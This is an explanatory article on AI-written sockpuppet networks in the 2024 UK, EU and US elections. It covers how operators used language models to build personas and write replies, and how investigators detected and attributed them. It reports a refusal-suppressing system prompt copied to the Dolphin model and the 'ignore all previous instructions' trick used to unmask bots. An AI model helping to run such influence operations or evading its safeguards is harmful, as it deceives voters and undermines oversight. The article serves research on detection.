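# AI bot networks posing as voters in the 2024 UK, EU and US elections

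## How AI bot networks pose as voters, and who can detect them

Voters elected the European Parliament in June 2024, the British House of Commons in July, and the US president and Congress in November. In the months around these elections, people running fake social media accounts used language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to write posts and replies that posed as the views of ordinary citizens. AI companies, university researchers and governments exposed several of these operations. Social media users accused many more accounts of being bots, but some of those accounts belonged to real voters.

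A sockpuppet is an account whose operator pretends to be someone else, in this case an ordinary voter. The invented identity, including its name, picture, biography and political views, is called a persona. A bot is an account that software controls at least in part, which is roughly the definition in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). A person can write all of a sockpuppet's posts, and a bot that is openly labelled as a bot isn't a sockpuppet. An AI bot network is a set of sockpuppet bots under common control that post text written mostly by a language model. Such a network usually serves an influence operation, which is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Attribution means judging who is behind the operation.

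AI bot networks can pose as voters without running themselves, and people managed the networks of 2024. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish networks of synthetic personas that people manage centrally from "swarms" of AI agents that coordinate and adapt by themselves. They found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale.

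AI bot networks are usually compared with the campaign that the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran during the 2016 US election. According to the charges in the Justice Department's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the company had an annual budget of millions of dollars and employed hundreds of people, more than 80 of them on its American project, to run accounts under stolen or fictitious American identities. These employees wrote posts, bought advertisements and recruited real Americans to stage rallies. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the campaign sought to polarise Americans and was part of the Russian government's covert support for its favoured candidate. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions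 or turnout, and uses it to illustrate the limits of human labour, because staff cost money, write slowly and can try out only a limited number of versions of a message.

### The work of a network, step by step

The operator of a bot network first needs social media accounts. Each requires an email address or something similar, and an operator who wants hundreds must register them in bulk or acquire existing ones. A language model is of little use at this stage. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that operators mostly used its models after they had acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they published finished posts.

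Next, the operators give each account a persona. A model can write a name and biography in seconds, and OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that operators used the company's models for both. Operators generate pictures with AI or steal them. Yang and Menczer studied a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts, mostly promoting cryptocurrency, that posted selfies stolen from Instagram and other sites.

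The operators then have to choose which posts to answer. Hardly anyone sees posts from a new account without followers, but a reply to a well-known politician's post is visible to that politician's readers. People decide which politicians and issues to target, and a model can help sift through the posts. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes how the operators of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, used the company's models to summarise large numbers of social media posts and assess their sentiment.

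Operators save the most by using AI to write replies. The operator gives the model a post to answer and specifies the persona, the side to take and the length. The model returns a reply that fits the conversation and is in the same language. In the five operations that OpenAI disrupted in early 2024, the operators produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone. Instead of commercial services, operators can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the developer cannot cut off a user. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models, running on ordinary hardware, reduced the time and cost of writing short political posts in character, though the experiments did not extend to real campaigns.

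Ordinary automation, which is older than language models, can post the replies. A model can do little here beyond helping to write or repair the code. The last task is harmless chatter, which makes an account look like a person with interests beyond one candidate. The accounts that *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) traced in the US election also replied to posts about baseball and hockey. Such filler takes a paid employee as long to write as propaganda does, but a model can generate it at little extra cost.

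Some operators also have their accounts reply to one another to simulate a conversation. OpenAI distinguishes this fake engagement from real engagement. Engagement means likes, reposts and replies, while views count only how often a platform displayed a post. OpenAI found that none of the five operations it examined had attracted an audience, even though their text was easy to produce.

### Meliorator

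The Russian software Meliorator combined several of these steps. On 9 July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two domains that the operators had used to register accounts. The department said that a deputy editor-in-chief of the Russian state broadcaster RT had led the software's development from 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and funding, and its members had access to the bot farm.

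The FBI and its American, Canadian and Dutch partners described the software in a joint advisory, *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024). Meliorator worked only on X, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram. The operators used it to spread disinformation to and about the United States, Ukraine, Israel and several EU members, including Germany and Poland.

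The operator's control panel had one tab for the false identities, called "souls". To create a soul, the operator picked an archetype, a kind of person with a given political outlook, and set any details that mattered. The program filled in the rest, including place, ideology and life story. Another tab held the "thoughts", the automated actions that one soul or a whole group would carry out, such as liking posts, reposting them or commenting on them with a video or a link.

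The developers built three types of account:

- Accounts with a full profile (photograph, cover picture, name, location and a short biography hinting at political views) did most of the work of spreading material.
- Accounts with little more than a user name existed mainly to "like" what others had already shared.
- Accounts built on data collected from the web gathered followers through heavy activity, then repeated and amplified disinformation from other accounts.

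One persona, "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, posted a video of Vladimir Putin calling parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania gifts from the Russian forces that had liberated them. The account had 23 followers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*. Another persona, posing as a constituent, replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war in Ukraine. Both posts date from late 2023, a year before the US election.

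AI played a smaller part in the bot farm than the announcement's phrase "AI-enhanced" might suggest. The Justice Department says the bot farm "used elements of AI to create fictitious social media profiles". The FBI and its partners say AI generated profile photographs for the accounts with full profiles, but they also credit Faker with photographs, biographical information and other details. Faker is a free programming tool that developers ordinarily use to fill test databases with made-up people, and it is not a language model. The agencies describe the accounts built on collected data as having "no AI-ties".

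There is even less evidence that AI wrote the text. The Justice Department mentions text generation only in a general explanation of what a bot farm may contain. The agencies say the software could formulate messages to suit each archetype, but they do not describe how it did so or name a language model. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, spoke of "AI-generated foreign disinformation", but the four posts that the department chose as examples were all videos, three of them of Putin. Meliorator was certainly a network of automated sockpuppets, with profiles created with some help from AI. The published evidence does not show whether it was an AI bot network in the sense used here, with a model writing the posts.

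### Bad Grammar

A much smaller operation provides better evidence of model-written comments. In its May 2024 report, OpenAI disclosed a network that it linked to individuals in Russia and nicknamed "Bad Grammar", partly for its ungrammatical English. The operators first used OpenAI's models to debug code, apparently for posting automatically on the messaging service Telegram. They then used the models to write comments on particular Telegram posts, and published the comments from at least a dozen accounts.

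In English, the operators asked for comments written as invented Americans from different demographic groups and both sides of politics. Sometimes two of these personas took opposing positions under the same post, which OpenAI thought might be meant to reach particular audiences or promote division. The comments covered immigration, economic hardship and the day's news, and often ended up arguing that the United States should not support Ukraine.

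The operators aimed most of their effort at three channels. In a sample from February 2024, they tried to generate replies to those three twice as often as to the next ten combined. One of the three channels where these Russian sockpuppets argued was supposedly run by a conservative American veteran, but Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already traced it to Iran.

Very few of the comments received a like or a reply. The operators mistakenly published some of the model's refusals. A prompt leak is a post that accidentally includes the model's instructions, a refusal or a statement that it is an AI. OpenAI could make its case without these leaks by matching text its models had generated to comments on Telegram. OpenAI's attribution of the operation to Russia is harder for outsiders to assess because the company did not publish its evidence.

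### Who can see what

An AI company can read the instructions for a persona, and the drafts, before anything appears in public, which other investigators normally cannot do. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that it does not always know how people distribute what its models produce. In the case of one Russian operation, it could not verify whether comments had appeared on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed the accounts. A company also cannot see what an operation generates after it stops using the company's models. In June 2024, OpenAI cut off an operation it called A2Z. Some of the accounts resumed in late August with a few posts that looked machine-written but had not come from OpenAI's models.

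Platforms hold the account data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta lists IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. A platform may use these signals to become confident that a network operates from a certain country. But DiResta, who analysed such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, says they do not always establish who runs the network, whether a government directs it or whether it achieved anything. A login record also does not show whether a person or a model wrote the post.

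Outside researchers work from public posts, which they can follow across several platforms. Twitter also used to give them data on the accounts it removed, but DiResta recounts that this cooperation collapsed within months of Elon Musk buying the company in October 2022. Prompt leaks are therefore very important to researchers, but they can mislead. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of the accounts by hand, 76 probably belonged to humans sharing text ChatGPT had written. The two researchers identified their network of 1,140 accounts only because the accounts kept linking to the same three websites, and the software they tried for recognising machine-written text could not tell the accounts from human ones. People can also fake leaks. In June 2024, a viral post on X seemed to expose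 a Russian troll who had run out of ChatGPT credit, but OpenAI established that its models could not have produced the post.

The other way to find a network from outside is to look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that varied, model-written text and irregular posting weaken this method. A researcher who finds a network may still be unable to identify its operator. One researcher told the German broadcaster DW that generative AI is likely to make attribution much more uncertain, and that a single person could easily be behind one network aimed at the US election.

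Governments can compel others to hand over records. In the Meliorator case, another US agency gave the FBI a tip about RT. The FBI then obtained the email addresses behind suspect accounts from X, traced their domains to a Google account, and followed a chain of recovery addresses to a phone number belonging to an RT employee. Governments can also seize infrastructure. The warrants ordered the company that had registered the two domains to redirect them to servers under FBI control, and an FBI official expected this to stop the operators from creating new profiles with those addresses, as CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* reported. No AI company or university could have compelled the records or seized the domains. But the public learns only what prosecutors decide to unseal, and in this case it did not learn about posts from October and November 2023 until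 July 2024.

### The Breakout Scale

Since none of these investigators can look into voters' heads, they tend to rate a network by how far its content travels. The common yardstick is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories, all of which rest on data that other researchers can observe and check:

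1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms or through several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

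OpenAI placed Bad Grammar in Category 1 and none of the five operations in its May 2024 report above Category 2.

This scale measures how far an operation spreads, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and an operation in a low category can still have a fair number of readers. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but works less well for others. Networks that work by replying are hard to rate, because a popular post's readers can see a reply under it even if nobody likes, shares or answers that reply.

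## Networks posing as American voters in the 2024 US election

On 30 September 2024, five weeks before polling day, Linvill and Warren of Clemson University in South Carolina described the most fully documented AI bot network of the American campaign. It had at least 686 accounts on X, which had published more than 130,000 posts, all replies to other people's posts. In their summary they say the network started in March 2024, but in describing its output they date the first post to 23 January. The January date is safer because it is tied to a specific post.

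The accounts posted little until mid-June. They began posting more just before Joe Biden and Donald Trump debated later that month, and on several days after that they published over 1,000 replies about the presidential race alone.

All the personas posed as conservatives and had European-sounding first names and surnames. Most had no biography, and the few that did used lines such as "Girl Mom :)" and "Christ is King!" Many profile pictures were simple cartoons, while others showed Trump, a traditional family, a Christian symbol or something military. The banner at the top of a profile often matched the picture in looks or theme, and Linvill and Warren concluded that a person had made at least some of these choices. A few accounts had the blue check mark that X gives to paying subscribers.

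The operators took sides in seven races and on two issues:

| Contest or issue | Position | Timing and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Presidency | For Trump; against Biden, then Kamala Harris and Tim Walz | Mostly from late June |
| Ohio Senate, Republican primary | For Frank LaRose, against Bernie Moreno | Vote on 19 March; over 1,200 posts |
| Arizona House seat, Republican primary | For Blake Masters, against Abraham Hamadeh | Vote on 30 July; over 2,800 posts |
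| Wisconsin Senate | Against Tammy Baldwin | Throughout, with a break in May and June |
| Pennsylvania, Montana and Ohio Senate | Against Bob Casey, Jon Tester and Sherrod Brown | Short bursts in May and June |
| World Health Organization pandemic treaty | Against | May |
| North Carolina voter identification law | For | Three bursts between late March and early September |

The accounts backed two candidates in Republican primaries, and both lost. The first burst of posts against Senators Casey, Tester and Brown attacked them over the pandemic treaty, so the same posts made up the campaign against the treaty. Most replies offered opinions, and few contained outright falsehoods. Each reply took its subject from the post it answered, so the pro-Trump replies covered whatever politicians and commentators were discussing.

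Much of the rest of the output was filler, in the form of replies about professional and college sports.

### From OpenAI to Dolphin

Much of what is known about the software comes from prompt leaks. On 7 May 2024 one account replied to Senator Brown with a greeting from "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". This is weak evidence, because models trained on ChatGPT's answers sometimes also claim to be made by OpenAI, and Linvill and Warren say only that the network "seems" to have begun with OpenAI. In June the operators switched to Dolphin, an open-weight model tuned to refuse fewer requests. The evidence for Dolphin is better because its name often appeared in the posts as a kind of signature.

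Some leaks contained phrases that made no sense in a political reply. Linvill and Warren traced them to a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any request. Dolphin's creator, Eric Hartford, had published the prompt on his blog as a way to suppress the model's remaining refusals, and the operators had apparently copied it.

Other leaks exposed the operators' instructions to the model, which were to answer from a right-wing perspective, keep within the character limit and avoid repeating the post it was answering. A reply about a baseball player included a note that it did not mention gambling, and one about a murder case and immigration included a note that it did not mention Israel. Another post, which the model had labelled an "unbiased tweet", praised Trump's economic record and complained that misleading media stories were helping Harris.

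These notes prove that a model wrote some of the posts. Linvill and Warren do not say how many of the 130,000 posts contained such a note, or how they tied each of the 686 accounts to the network. The case for the rest therefore depends on how similar the accounts were.

The move to Dolphin also left OpenAI unable to act against the operators. Output rose in the month of the move, but the presidential debate took place that month too, so the timing does not show that the new model caused the increase.

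### Likes, reposts and views

By mid-September, the roughly 130,000 posts had attracted 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. That was an average of about eight reactions per account. The average account had 24 followers, most of which looked fake.

A typical post received "several dozen" views. If that means 30 to 60, the network collected roughly 4 to 8 million views, with one like or repost for every 700 to 1,400 of them. The true total could be higher, because a few replies under very popular posts can get far more views than a typical one. The total can also overstate how many people read the replies, because someone who read the replies under Trump's posts every day could account for hundreds of views, and a reply counts as viewed even if the reader scrolls past it. The low number of likes does not show whether the replies influenced those who did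 read them.

The accounts never answered anyone who replied to them. This kept them from winning arguments, but it also protected them from a trick that works only on bots that answer. X users had begun to unmask bots by telling them to ignore all previous instructions and then giving them a new task. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) recounts how a user named Toby Muresianu used this method to get an account that claimed to be a disgruntled Democratic voter to write a poem.

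### One person or an organisation?

Linvill and Warren thought it "highly unlikely" that a lone ideologue or hobbyist ran the network, given the number of accounts, the effort spent designing them and the technical skill involved. They also doubted that a foreign state was responsible, because the mix of candidates and issues did not look like one a government would choose. They called a domestic campaign "possible, if not likely". Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) put this more firmly, reporting that the two researchers believed the operators were probably working for a domestic political group.

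Elise Thomas, who researches state-linked influence operations, found another pro-Trump network on X. She first identified at least several dozen accounts, and had found more by election day, when DW reported on them. Many had blue check marks. A few elaborate personas, apparently active since late June, wrote posts that the other accounts amplified. Some accounts used outdated hashtags such as Trump2020, and one called "Trump Nation" posted that it was an AI assistant developed by OpenAI. Some argued with themselves. One contradicted an election fraud claim made by Elon Musk, and Thomas guessed that OpenAI's safeguards were the reason.

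Thomas concluded from these mistakes that nobody was reading the posts before they went out. She wrote that either a group or one person could have built the network. She declined to name a suspect and passed the accounts to OpenAI. X suspended them unusually quickly.

In August, the Australian security company CyberCX had made a similar judgement about a much larger set of accounts. Its report *Green Cicada Network* (2024) describes at least 5,000 accounts on X "almost certainly" controlled by a single system built on a language model. The system reworded divisive posts by real users and published them as new posts and replies. These were mainly about American politics, but also covered disputes in Australia, the UK, western Europe, India and Japan. Most accounts were dormant, though activity had risen sharply in July. CyberCX thought the system was still experimental and unlikely to have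 much political influence at that stage.

CyberCX linked Green Cicada to China. The system probably used a Chinese-language model, and CyberCX found connections to an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University in Beijing and with Zhipu AI, a prominent Chinese developer. But the company also said that one person may have developed the whole system and that it may have run on high-end consumer hardware.

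If CyberCX is right, the number of accounts is poor evidence that an organisation ran the network. The operators of the network Clemson described needed to add fewer than three accounts a day between late January and the end of September. They published about 520 replies a day, or one every three minutes, which a single computer with an open-weight model could produce. At five minutes per account, one person could have chosen the pictures for all 686 accounts in 57 hours. There is also little sign of much technical skill, since the operators borrowed a published system prompt and let the model's notes slip into public posts for months.

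Green Cicada is an imperfect comparison, however, because it is an experimental system and most of its accounts are inactive. It shows that one person might build a large network, but it is weaker evidence of whether one person would keep up a campaign for eight months.

The choice of targets is better evidence against a hobbyist. A devoted Trump supporter might attack Harris every day, but would have less obvious reason to publish 1,200 posts for Frank LaRose in Ohio, take up North Carolina's voter identification law, and then publish 2,800 posts about a House primary in Arizona. These targets look more like the work of somebody with clients, or with instructions from a political group. Linvill and Warren ruled out an amateur acting from conviction, while Thomas and CyberCX estimated how many people such a system needs, so all of them may be right. One paid technician could have run the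 Clemson network for an organisation. Linvill and Warren had no payment or registration records to identify that organisation, and the domestic operator remains an inference from what the accounts posted.

### Storm-2035

Investigators had firmer evidence about a small Iranian operation because they could combine several companies' records. Microsoft, which called the operation Storm-2035, had already exposed some of its websites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) describes the company's ban, in August 2024, of a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write for the operation. Meta then confirmed that the operation's one Instagram account belonged to an Iranian network that Meta had disrupted in December 2022.

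The operators used ChatGPT to write articles, typically 700 to 900 words long, for five websites that posed as progressive or conservative news outlets. They also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish for about a dozen accounts on X, some posing as Trump supporters and others as supporters of his Democratic opponent. One account attacked Harris over immigration and climate policy with the hashtag #DumpKamala, while another warned against Trump with #DumpTrump. The operators produced some of the comments by asking the model to rewrite what a real user had written.

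Besides the American election, the accounts posted about Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympic Games, Venezuela and the rights of Latin Americans in the United States. The Instagram account posed as a supporter of Scottish independence. The accounts' posts about fashion and beauty served the same purpose as the Clemson network's posts about sports.

Most of the social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing the articles. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale. The operators tried to exaggerate its impact. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), one of them asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that exposure by Microsoft proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI did not find that article online.

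### PromptPasta in 2025

Another network began posting shortly before the 2024 vote and continued well into Trump's second term. Alethea, an American company that investigates online influence campaigns, found at least 400 of its accounts on X. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) takes its name from "copypasta", a block of text that people copy and paste online. The accounts instead posted many slightly different versions of the same message, which were harder for Alethea's software to match than exact copies.

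Before the election, some of the accounts posed as disappointed voters who could no longer support Harris, and a few said they would not vote at all. Others introduced themselves with phrases such as "I'm a proud Arizona Republican" and said they were voting for Trump. After Trump took office, they praised the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Like the accounts Clemson studied, they posted only replies, usually 5 to 15 minutes after the original post.

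The operators had poor control over what the accounts said. In January 2025 about a fifth of the posts mentioned the television presenter Rachel Maddow, and the same account might praise her one day and condemn her another. About 140 accounts demanded that the government release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. When the Justice Department announced in July that it would not publish a client list, some defended the decision and others accused Trump of lying. Alethea thinks the model's posts reflected the mood of other users instead of a fixed script.

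At least one account posted what looked like a model's error message. Alethea tried several models and got exactly the same wording from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not every time it repeated the prompt. Alethea rightly treats this as a clue rather than proof. When it asked Gemini where the message came from, Gemini's output named Google, but this adds very little to the evidence.

A second group, the Bot Blocker Project, studied the network under another name. The group, also known as Antibot4Navalny, usually tracks operations linked to the Kremlin. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* summarises its study of more than 1,360 accounts on X. Alethea says these accounts are the network its own report first identified. The findings are consistent with this. Bot Blocker found that about 80 per cent of the accounts were created in September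 and October 2024, just before the first posts Alethea identified, and both groups describe automated pro-Trump accounts that took up the Epstein files. The "at least 400" accounts Alethea reported therefore appear to be part of the larger set.

The Insider writes that the network "received" 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views, but the accounts almost certainly posted those replies. That would be about 400 replies a day over the ten months that Bot Blocker examined, close to the 390 a day that Alethea measured for its smaller set. Each reply would have averaged 38 views, in line with Clemson's "several dozen". Receiving 123,000 replies would have made the network far more popular than any other in this field.

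Nearly half of the posts drew a like or a comment, according to The Insider, whereas at most one post in 23 in the Clemson network could have drawn a like or a repost. Clemson's figures leave out comments, which may explain part of the gap. The Insider does not report how many of the responses came from real people.

The connection with the Clemson network itself is less clear. The Insider credits both Clemson and Alethea with first detecting the accounts, and the accounts Bot Blocker found, like those in the Clemson network, praised Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state. But if 80 per cent of the 1,360 accounts date from September and October 2024, only about 270 were created at other times. The Clemson network had grown steadily since early 2024, so most of its 686 accounts must be missing from Bot Blocker's set. The same operator may have created a new batch, but praise for the same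 Ohio politician is weak evidence of this.

It is also unclear who ran the accounts in 2025. Bot Blocker classes the network as domestic political bots. Alethea's report names no operator and finds no link to a foreign government, although a later notice from the company cites experts who described the network as the work of "state actors". Most posts appeared on weekdays between 9 am and 6 pm Eastern time, which could reflect American office hours or a schedule set to reach American readers. American subject matter is also weak evidence of where the operators were. The Insider reported on seven accounts posing as Frenchmen who had moved to the United States, and X's location feature placed all seven in Thailand.

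### The Chinese networks in 2026

Green Cicada, or a very similar network, reappeared after the election. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) describe accounts that claimed to belong to people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines and posted AI-generated commentary on each country's politics and culture. They judged it "very likely" that the network originated in China, based on how the accounts coordinated their messages and how the text was constructed.

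The network had 130 accounts, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026). The 27 "Australians" were stolen accounts that mixed posts about local community life with messages favourable to China. In November 2025, accounts from all three groups spread allegations against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. X suspended the network after the Australian news site Crikey asked about it. The Clemson researchers told Crikey that the network resembled Green Cicada in its technology and behaviour. This resemblance is good evidence that the method survived, though it less strongly suggests that the same people were using it.

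Spamouflage, the older Chinese network, was also active before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Tang (2026) reported in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* that Graphika, a research company, had found accounts on X posing as American voters and questioning the integrity of the elections, with tactics much like those of 2024. Tang does not mention AI being used to write the posts. Linvill told her that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans".

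## Fake and suspected voters in the 2024 EU and UK elections

The best documented AI bot network around the European Parliament election of 6 to 9 June 2024 posted mostly about Azerbaijan. OpenAI cut off the network's operators in early June and named it A2Z. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes about 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook and estimates that the total was likely in the hundreds.

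The operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies for the personas, analyse other people's posts and comments, and draft and proofread replies. They then published the replies in at least eleven languages, including Turkish, Persian, Armenian, French, German, Italian and Polish.

Because the models processed a conversation before drafting a reply, the operators could steer an existing argument towards their own subject. When two people were arguing about whether Italy should leave NATO, an A2Z account replied that NATO protects Italy and that Italy should work with Azerbaijan on energy security. Other comments defended the Azerbaijani government's human rights record or praised it for hosting the UN climate conference.

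European politics was a secondary topic. Some Facebook accounts criticised President Emmanuel Macron in French and supported the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's far-right party. A comment in German praised an interview with a politician from the far-right Alternative for Germany and said the EU should worry about its internal affairs. The personas shared no ideology. One posed as an American liberal and attacked Trump, while another wrote that people had to support Trump more than ever.

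This mix of topics, which also included cryptocurrency and investment in the United Arab Emirates, led OpenAI to suggest that A2Z might be a commercial service. If so, the comments supporting the National Rally could have been written for a client or to disguise the messages about Azerbaijan. In its full October report, OpenAI labels the operation "US-origin" but names no company or customer.

Few people followed or responded to A2Z's accounts. The most-followed account OpenAI found on X had 222 followers, and a typical account had about 15 to 20. Posts on X usually drew fewer than ten reactions. Facebook posts usually drew five or fewer, and the most successful drew 36. OpenAI placed A2Z at the top of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale because some real people did reply, at times to contradict the fake accounts.

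After the ban, the accounts OpenAI had identified stopped posting and did not post during the EU vote, the British election on 4 July or the French parliamentary election that Macron called after the EU results. Some resumed in late August, apparently using another model for a few posts. The operators had relied on one company for so many tasks that a single ban stopped them for the whole election season. But such a ban works only until the operators find another model, as those of the Clemson network did that June.

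### AI and older methods around the EU vote

A2Z was a small part of the interference that investigators recorded. The European Commission's *Known information interference operations during the June 2024 elections* (2024), a working memo based on reports from public authorities, fact-checkers and technology companies, records no operation capable of disrupting the vote. According to the memo, AI "does not seem to have been used to a large extent". The Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025) also reports no major incidents, despite an increase in disinformation about the EU.

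The memo's main figure on AI comes from the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers. About 4 per cent of the disinformation that fact-checkers identified in the weeks before the vote contained AI-generated content, down from 5 per cent in the preceding months. This figure is a poor measure of how common AI-written personas were, because fact-checkers examine claims that can be true or false. Most of the A2Z comments that OpenAI published are opinions, which fact-checkers would have had little reason to check.

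Most of the operations in the memo used older methods, and several did not involve posing as voters at all:

| Operation | Method | AI use reported in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Doppelganger | Imitations of seven real news outlets and 47 invented ones, with thousands of fake accounts linking to their articles | Some text, alongside manual work |
| Matryochka | One set of sockpuppets posted fake reports and graffiti; another pressed journalists and fact-checkers to investigate them | None |
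| Overload | Posts and over 200 emails sent fake material to 800 newsrooms and fact-checking organisations | None |
| Portal Kombat | Websites named "Pravda" carried pro-Russian stories in many languages | None |
| Hacks of the Czech and Polish news agencies | Intruders published false stories on the agencies' own sites | None |

Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign against support for Ukraine, comes closest to an AI bot network. The Commission reports that its operators bought several OpenAI accounts through five email addresses. In May 2024, OpenAI disclosed that they had used its models to write comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and the meme site 9GAG. More than 1,200 posts on X in June fitted Doppelganger's pattern and drew over 4 million views. The Commission does not say how many of those posts a model wrote or how many came from personas posing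 as ordinary citizens.

In May 2024, Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Adversarial Threat Report*, Meta's quarterly account of the networks it removes, that most of the inauthentic activity aimed at the EU on Meta's platforms was domestic. Many of those responsible had links to local candidates or campaigns. They used fake accounts to like, share and comment on politicians' posts, mostly ahead of local elections. Meta's David Agranovich said at a briefing that the foreign attempts mainly sought to weaken support for Ukraine (Euronews, 2024).

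One of the domestic networks, with 104 Facebook accounts, posed as Croatian voters. Meta linked it to people in the youth organisation of the governing party, HDZ. When the operators failed to attract an audience to their own pages, they commented on other people's. One persona, supposedly a man with a military background, posted memes that mocked right-wing candidates as puppets of Viktor Orbán and Vladimir Putin. Another was an environmentalist who criticised the mayor of Zagreb and praised HDZ. The operators gave accounts faces made by a generative adversarial network, an older AI technique for making realistic pictures. Meta does not mention a language model, so this network shows that party activists could do by hand much of what A2Z did.

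Of the six new networks in that report, Meta suspected AI-written comments in only one. It traced the accounts to STOIC, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv. They posed as Jewish students and African Americans, among others, and targeted audiences in the United States and Canada. In the next *Adversarial Threat Report*, published in August, Franklin, Torrey and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI had given operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". Meta's *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report lists six networks that the company removed in the first half of 2024 and that targeted at least one European country.

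These sources support the view that AI-written personas played a small part, but they are not independent of one another. The Commission relied heavily on OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for its judgement about AI, and each company has an interest in showing that its defences work. A careful operator using an open-weight model could have evaded all three companies' defences.

### Stop News and Bet Bot

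OpenAI disclosed little activity aimed at Britain. The Iranian operation Storm-2035 ran one Instagram persona, which supported Scottish independence. Two other networks had British websites or personas, but OpenAI did not list either among the networks that had posted about elections.

The first, which OpenAI called Stop News, came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. It imitated the press more than voters. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), the operators used its models to write articles for websites posing as British and African news outlets, and short comments for accounts on X. Most of the English text covered British news, sport and culture, though one site mixed in criticism of Ukraine and of British support for it. Meta had found fictitious journalists from the same operation, with matching profile pictures across several platforms.

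Stop News's posts drew few or no reactions, and most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers. OpenAI still placed it in Category 3, higher than A2Z, because a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire had announced "information partnerships" with its websites. It is unclear how the operators arranged these partnerships or what they hoped to gain. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes their new attempts the following year to produce material aimed at Africa and the UK, with videos made using other companies' AI tools.

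The second network, Bet Bot, had much more convincing British personas, but its operators were selling gambling. OpenAI's *Bet Bot* (2024) describes fake football fans on X, some of whom claimed to live in Manchester or Liverpool. The operators reached OpenAI's models through an Israeli start-up and used them to write biographies, find accounts to follow and draft replies. They typically replied to short exchanges that at least two people had already joined. One persona, "Ollie Smith", replied to a comment about England's match against Slovakia on 30 June, four days before the general election.

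Each account usually also posted a few times about British or American politics, without consistently supporting any party. OpenAI concluded that the public comments were a disguise for private messages with links to gambling sites. Bet Bot's political posts were filler, as posts about sport had been for the political accounts in the Clemson network. They were unlikely to influence many people, because most accounts had only a handful of followers, many of them other Bet Bot accounts. But someone who saw one during the campaign could easily have mistaken a gambling advertiser for a political operation.

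### Ten suspicious accounts on X

During the British campaign, the campaigning organisation Global Witness looked for bots among accounts posting about migration and climate change. It collected up to 500 posts for each of several hashtags, such as #stoptheboats and #climatecrisis, and checked the accounts for these warning signs:

- more than 200 posts in a day during the past year
- an average of more than 60 posts a day since the account opened
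- reposts making up more than 90 per cent of its output
- fewer than 1,000 followers
- a username ending in a long string of apparently random numbers
- no profile picture of the owner

The investigators suspected an account of being a bot if it showed at least three warning signs, including a very high volume of posts. They then removed any that a real person seemed to control, which left ten. Together, these ten had published more than 60,000 posts since Rishi Sunak called the election on 22 May, an average of at least 140 a day per account.

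That is a lot, but it does not prove automation, because someone who spends ten seconds on each repost can share 200 posts in just over half an hour. Global Witness called the ten accounts "bot-like" and acknowledged that outsiders often cannot be sure whether an account is a bot. It also had no evidence that any British party was paying for or using bots.

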